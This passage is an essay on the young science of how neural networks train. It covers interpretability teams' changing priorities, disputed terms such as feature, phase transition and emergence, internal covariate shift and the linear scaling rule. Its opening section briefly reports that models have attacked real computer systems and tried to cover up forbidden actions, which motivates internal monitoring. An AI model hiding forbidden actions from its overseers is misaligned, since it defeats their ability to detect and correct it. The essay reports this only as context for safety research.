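Interpretability researchers, however, have been changing their plans. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study, was a co-author. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to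 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors need to inspect internal activity. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. These reasons don't show that a full explanation is impossible. But learning mechanics was supposed to provide foundations for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, and two leading teams no longer make such an account their main goal.

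The change also gives a theory of training a different use. Lindsey's team wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Both would require a theory of which features a network learns from which data, which sharpness and scaling exponents don't provide. This part of learning mechanics has the fewest results so far.

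## Why do researchers lack a shared vocabulary for training?

Researchers have not yet agreed on what a "feature" is, and they need to before anyone can predict which features a network will learn. Several other common terms for what happens in training also lack an agreed definition. Part of the cause is that people who train large models know a great deal that they have never stated in a form others could test.

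### Rules of thumb, logs and recipes

Researchers share some of this knowledge as short advice. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, an index of the open project's experiments, gives the conclusion of a study of learning rate schedules as "Cosine is best. High LR is important. WSD isn't terrible." (Cosine and WSD are two ways of varying the learning rate over a training run.) The index links to the measurements, but the advice leaves out what learning rate counts as high, and for which models.

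Run logs have far more detail. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI says it released its day-to-day logbook for a model with 175 billion weights so that other researchers could build on the work. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the same run. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, and the run recovered. They chose a checkpoint where the loss scalar was still "healthy", meaning 1 or above. The loss scalar is a number that multiplies the loss so that small gradients don't round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. The software lowers it when gradients overflow, so a crash in the scalar is a sign of exploding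 gradients. Because the team went back and lowered the learning rate at the same time, the recoveries don't show which change was needed.

Developers also inherit knowledge through recipes. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the first Qwen models started from Llama's architecture and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's. A team that copies a recipe gets settings that took others years to find, but usually no record of the failed experiments behind them. The playbook says that published reports include only what worked, and it describes how its own team restarted a training run after a trillion tokens. It also warns against trusting intuition. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like excellent training text.

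Much of what researchers learn about training stays private. Hugging Face began training open models after GPT-3 because its staff worried that this knowledge would remain in a few industry labs. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that matter are left out of the final paper.

Experienced people can disagree about the same loss curve even when everything about the training run is public. Marin's developers published the loss curve of their 32-billion-weight model while it was training, and it had many spikes. Some outsiders told them the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The two groups had no agreed measure of how bad a spike has to be to doom a run.

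### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers had collected many tricks that worked but didn't understand why they worked. François Chollet, also at Google, later made a similar complaint in *Science*, describing people who chose learning rates by "folklore and magic spells" (quoted in Bownds, 2018).

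Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, because useful inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, because nobody could prove that training would converge.

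That history is a good reason not to reject a method for lack of theory. But *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same week, argues that LeCun was partly answering points Rahimi had not made. This seems right, judging by the remedies Rahimi and a co-author, Ben Recht, proposed afterwards, none of which requires giving up a working method. They wanted researchers to remove parts of an algorithm one at a time, check whether an improvement in one area makes another worse, and study small "toy problems" as physicists do.

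*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the state of machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon. The comparison is useful because definitions were a large part of what changed in cryptography. In 1949, Shannon defined perfect secrecy to mean that intercepting the encrypted message does not change the probability of any possible original message. People could then prove whether a cipher had this property. Before that, they could only report that nobody had broken it yet.

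Training has no equivalent so far. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

### Names for the subject

Researchers haven't settled on a name for the subject either. ICML, another large conference, lists the position paper by Biderman's group under a title that says a science of AI must study "learning dynamics". The preprint uses "training dynamics" instead. The ICML abstract also uses "learning dynamics" for one of the four research areas the paper surveys, so the phrase refers to both the whole subject and a part of it. In the preprint, that part is called "simplicity bias".

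In 2024, Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland defined "learning dynamics" more narrowly, as how learning one training example changes a model's predictions on other examples. This effect is close to what the neural tangent kernel measures, and the definition would leave out most work on attention heads or weight norms.

"Learning mechanics" and "developmental interpretability" name research programmes, so the terms include assumptions about what an answer should look like. Researchers in learning mechanics, in the strict sense, look for equations that give numerical predictions, while those in developmental interpretability look for transitions governed by the shape of the loss. The study that found induction heads forming early in training counts as training dynamics by any definition, and the formation of those heads is the kind of event that developmental interpretability is meant to explain.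 But the study isn't learning mechanics in the strict sense, because it has no equation that predicts when the heads will form.

Defining a result in different ways does more harm than using different names for the subject. Two groups can report the same finding when they have measured different things, whereas competing names mainly make papers harder to find.

### Two meanings of "feature"

In interpretability, a feature is usually a variable that the network encodes in its activations, such as whether a word is a verb. Many researchers expect each feature to correspond to a direction in a layer's activations. In the theory of lazy and rich training, features are the hidden activations, and a network "learns features" if they change substantially during training.

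Researchers using these meanings can reach opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose two ReLU neurons start with weights that let a linear probe tell whether two inputs are equal. Training then changes only the output weights, and the finished network can tell equal pairs from unequal ones. An interpretability researcher would be right to say that the network has a feature for equality, and a theorist would also be right to say that it learned no features, because its hidden activations never changed.

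Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of random, untrained networks. If a feature only has to be an interpretable direction, as in the interpretability meaning, then these networks have features too. Simon's group lists a formal definition of features among the field's open problems, and notes that interpretability researchers also lack a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

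Theorists have a version of this problem too. The first open problem in Telgarsky's conference slides, *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, is to determine under what conditions gradient descent learns features, but the talk leaves interpretability out of its scope. Someone could solve that problem completely without telling interpretability researchers which directions in a language model to look at.

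### When is a sudden change a phase transition?

"Phase" has even more uses. Biderman's group describes induction heads as forming in a phase transition, without defining the term. Trott uses "phases" both for periods in which a language model's predictions resemble counts of longer and longer word sequences and for periods in which runs with different seeds become more or less alike. Marin's developers divide their run into four phases, meaning stretches with different settings. They also describe a "phase shift" near step 190,000, when the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there.

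That last change had nothing to do with the model. The loss on held-out text was unaffected, so the developers suspected the order of the data. Their program chose the example at position x by computing

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N,

where N is the number of examples. This uses every example once if a and N have no common factor, but a very small or very large a can keep neighbouring examples together, so a long run of batches may come from similar documents. With a better shuffle, the shift disappeared.

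In physics, a phase transition is a change in a system's settled state as a control parameter, such as temperature, varies. For example, water's density drops by a factor of about 1,600 when it boils at normal pressure. Such a jump is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, so physicists check whether a change becomes sharper as the system grows. A sudden change over time, such as a ball speeding up as it rolls off a table, isn't enough to count as a phase transition.

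The two-layer linear network solved by Saxe and colleagues is a good test case for the word "transition", because its S-shaped learning curve has a known formula. For a mode with s = 1, the climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength takes a time of ln(81)/2, or about 2.2. From a starting strength of 0.001, the wait until the half-way point is 3.45, so the climb lasts 64% as long as the wait. From a starting strength of one in a million, the climb takes just as long but the wait doubles to 6.9, so the ratio falls to 32%. The curve is smooth at any actual starting strength, but it approaches a step as the starting weights shrink toward zero, if time is measured as a fraction of the wait. Anyone who calls such a curve a transition should therefore say which limit makes it sharp, and check that it sharpens as that limit is approached.

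Some results on training come closer to the physical meaning. In the work on ungrokking, the control parameter was the size of the training set, and networks stopped generalising below a critical size. Singular learning theory also has a proper definition. A Bayesian learner with n examples favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n·L + λ·ln n,

where L is the region's lowest loss per example and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose that region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B but a λ that is lower by 10. A wins while n is small. B takes over when 0.01n exceeds 10·ln n, at about 9,100 examples. This is a transition in the amount of data, though, and it doesn't follow that gradient descent will jump from A to B at some training step. Jesse Hoogland and co-authors used the more modest word "stages" in the title of their paper on transformers.

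### Emergence and the choice of metric

The most widely used definition of emergence comes from Jason Wei and co-authors, who in 2022 called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This definition compares models of different sizes, but researchers also say that abilities emerge during a single training run.

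Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jump may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the score rises from 0.6% to 11% and then to 60%. The model has improved steadily, but on a graph of the scores it seems to acquire the ability suddenly.

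They tested this on the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, the jumps mostly turned into smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough metric.

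One reply is that a harsh metric can be the right one. A user who needs the product of two numbers gains nothing from getting most of the digits right, and someone assessing a dangerous ability may care only about complete success. This is true, but it is about how useful the answer is, not whether anything changed abruptly in the model. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and co-authors gave a stronger reply. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size and found that some abilities stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics.

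Schaeffer's group explicitly did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and internal measurements support both sides. In grokking, test accuracy jumped while excluded loss rose steadily over thousands of epochs, so much of the apparent suddenness came from measuring accuracy. But the change that accompanied induction heads appeared in the loss, which gives partial credit for every token, so the scoring rule can't explain it.

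### A term that failed its test

Batch normalisation, the rescaling of each neuron's input, made deep image classifiers much faster to train. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, argued that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift". They coined this term for the constant change in the distribution of a layer's inputs, which happens because the layers below it are learning too.

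Many researchers repeated the explanation. In the alchemy talk, Rahimi used it as an example and asked whether the audience would like to see evidence that the method reduces internal covariate shift, or to know what internal covariate shift is.

Shibani Santurkar and co-authors tested the explanation in 2018 by adding random noise after the normalisation layers, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. The noise made the inputs to each layer shift more than in a network without normalisation. If the explanation were right, training should have slowed badly, but the noisy network trained almost as fast as the normalised network without noise, and much faster than the one without normalisation.

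A defender could answer that the real concern was always how much an update to the lower layers spoils the update to a higher one, not the shifting distributions. The researchers therefore measured this too, by computing a layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it and taking the size of the difference.

The two measures give different values in the two-weight network with the loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)². With both weights at 0.5, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, updating the first weight changes it to 0.5375, which shifts the hidden activation by 0.0375. The same update changes the gradient for the second weight from −0.375 to −0.393, a change of 0.018. In larger networks, the two measures need not rise and fall together. Networks with batch normalisation often had at least as much internal covariate shift, by the gradient measure, as networks without it.

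Santurkar's group proposed that normalisation helps by smoothing the loss surface, so that the gradient stays reliable over a longer step. Smoothness is easier to measure, but the measurements also need careful interpretation because, in full-batch training, the learning rate largely determines the level at which sharpness settles.

The noise experiment was simple enough to do in 2015. It came three years later partly because the term had no agreed measurement, so there was no definite claim to contradict. Incentives may also matter. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that researchers have no formal way to challenge published claims, which pushes disputes into venues without impartial judges. The argument over alchemy, for example, took place in an award speech and an online post.

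### A rule of thumb that gained a derivation

Under the linear scaling rule, a developer who makes batches k times as large also multiplies the learning rate by k. Alex Krizhevsky used the rule in 2014, although he noted that in theory the multiplier should be √k. That multiplier keeps the noise in each step constant, but the theory didn't account for larger batches meaning fewer steps.

In 2017, Priya Goyal and co-authors at Facebook made the rule famous by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet in one hour with 256 GPUs. They multiplied both the batch size and the learning rate by 32, raising the batch size from 256 images to 8,192 and the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2. Accuracy was about the same as with small batches.

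Their justification was informal. Write g_j for the gradient on batch j. After k ordinary steps, the weights have moved by

−η × [g₁(θ₁) + g₂(θ₂) + … + g_k(θ_k)].

One step on all k batches together, with learning rate kη, moves them by

−kη × (1/k) × [g₁(θ₁) + g₂(θ₁) + … + g_k(θ₁)].

The factors of k cancel, so the only difference is the weights at which the gradients are computed. If the gradients hardly change over k steps, both routes end at nearly the same weights. The rule should therefore fail when gradients change quickly, as they do at the start of training, and Goyal's group had to raise the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs.

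Theorists then derived the rule by treating training as a smooth motion with random kicks, as Simon and colleagues recount. If Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples and dW is random noise, the motion is

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηΣ/B) dW.

Only the ratio η/B appears, which gives the linear rule, and a similar derivation gives the √k rule for Adam. In 2021, Zhiyuan Li, Sadhika Malladi and Sanjeev Arora also derived a testable condition that must hold for the linear rule to work.

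Smooth motion only approximates training, and the approximation becomes inaccurate when steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. Goyal's group lost accuracy when they raised the batch size well beyond 8,192.

Both ideas began as plausible explanations, but the scaling rule contained two numbers that anyone could change, and it predicted equal accuracy, which people could test. They could therefore find the rule's limits while using it.

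### What a usable term needs

"Memorised" is one of the better terms in the field. The researchers who tried to forecast memorisation tested whether a model reproduced 32 tokens exactly. Because this definition specifies a quantity, a procedure and a threshold, they could discover that their forecasts missed too many texts. However, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models can often reconstruct a text built from a common template after seeing it only once, and the test can't distinguish this from memorisation.

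A small difference in the procedure can change the question. For example, a researcher who wants to know which training examples caused a behaviour can imagine shuffling the data and training again, or can keep the actual order of the run fixed. These approaches give different answers because examples seen late in training have more influence, and Biderman's group complains that papers often confuse the two.

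A term also needs to specify the training data. Many claims about "language models" rest on models whose training text is at least 90% English. Counts can also be hard to compare when a term doesn't set a threshold. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that three models finished training with "zero loss spikes". That is impressive on any reasonable definition, but whether another run had two spikes or twenty depends on how large a jump in the loss must be to count as a spike.

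When researchers average over seeds, they treat whatever differs between runs as noise. That is sensible for the final loss, but it would be a mistake for a mechanism that appears in half of the runs, since the average would describe none of them. Measurements should also stay the same when the network is rewritten in an equivalent form, or come with a statement of which form they apply to. Sharpness, for example, can change when the weights are rescaled, even if the network computes the same function. Finally, someone using the term should be able to name a result that would prove them wrong.

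### "The learning rate is too high"

Engineers often say that a learning rate is too high, and they can mean at least three things: the loss diverged or spiked, the rate exceeded the textbook limit of 2 divided by the sharpness, or a lower rate produced a better model. These meanings can conflict. Full-batch training usually settles at the textbook limit and still makes progress, so by the second meaning the rate would nearly always be borderline. A run can also spike several times and finish with a lower loss than a steadier one.

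The third meaning is the easiest to turn into a test. The numbers below are only an example.

| What the term needs | A testable version of "the learning rate is too high" |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Final loss in nats per token, compared with runs at half the rate |
| Procedure | Same network, optimiser, batch size, schedule and number of tokens |
| Data | Same training text, and one fixed set of held-out text |
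| Threshold | Worse by more than 0.01 nats |
| Stability across seeds | Average over five seeds at each rate |
| Equivalent rewritings | Same way of storing and scaling the weights in all runs |
| Refuting result | Halving the rate brings no such improvement |

If the final loss typically varies by 0.004 nats between seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.0025. A gap of 0.01 is then four times the standard error. With one run at each rate, the standard error would be 0.0057, and the same gap could easily be luck.

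The table has a row on rewritings because a learning rate that is stable for one version of a network can be too high for another version that gives the same outputs, as the two-weight network showed.

Engineers can't do ten full runs of a very large model, so they have to judge from less evidence. OPT-175B recovered after its developers lowered the learning rate, which fits the diagnosis. But to test it, they would also have had to restart from the same checkpoint at the old rate. Marin's 32-billion-weight run shows the risk of diagnosing too quickly. The developers noticed that large gradients came before spikes, so they tightened the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. Then they limited the size of unusually large updates, and later tried a different optimiser. The spikes kept returning until the developers switched to an architecture that normalises queries and keys in the attention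 layers.

One could still say that the learning rate was too high for the old architecture. The developers acknowledge that better settings might have made the change unnecessary, since Meta apparently trained larger Llama 3 models without it. But saying that the rate was too high for this architecture is different from saying that it was too high in general, because it suggests changing the architecture rather than lowering the rate.

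### Should the field agree on terms now?

Several groups are trying to give the subject a common basis. Public checkpoint suites let researchers compare measurements on the same models. The *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* team launched a website with open questions, tutorials and a discussion forum. *Learning Mechanics DeCal* (2026), a university course, takes much of its reading from that paper and tells students that they may be helping to found a new science.

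Courses and reading lists spread a vocabulary quickly, whether or not it is the right one. *Quick paper review*, on the Alignment Forum, calls the paper more a manifesto for one research agenda than a neutral assessment. People starting a new programme have to argue for it, but students who learn the field from its reading list will also learn its proponents' view of which quantities matter. Someone trained in developmental interpretability would start from a different list.

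The main argument against agreeing on terms early is that it can preserve a bad concept. Internal covariate shift, for example, spread because it had a memorable name and a convincing story. Agreeing on standard measures carries the same risk. Many researchers adopted one similarity score for representations before others found that it favours wide networks. Similarly, in LeCun's history of neural networks, a community that insisted on what its theory could handle neglected the methods that later succeeded.

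Trott doubts, on more philosophical grounds, that any fixed procedure will ever settle questions about what a language model does. On this view, researchers should state what they want to explain and which assumptions they make, then build up evidence from many sides. This is good advice for a word like "understanding", but less convincing for a term like "loss spike", where people disagree mainly because they haven't said what they count as one.

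Agreeing on how to measure something is much safer than agreeing on what it is. Biderman and colleagues use temperature to show how a later theory can derive what an earlier one took as its starting point. Thermometer makers had settled on the freezing and boiling points of water as reference points by the eighteenth century, long before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules, and their readings remained usable afterwards. Marin's filter for bad updates, a modest example of the same approach, flags any update whose norm is more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. That may turn out to be a poor definition of instability, but anyone with the log can recompute the flags using a better one.
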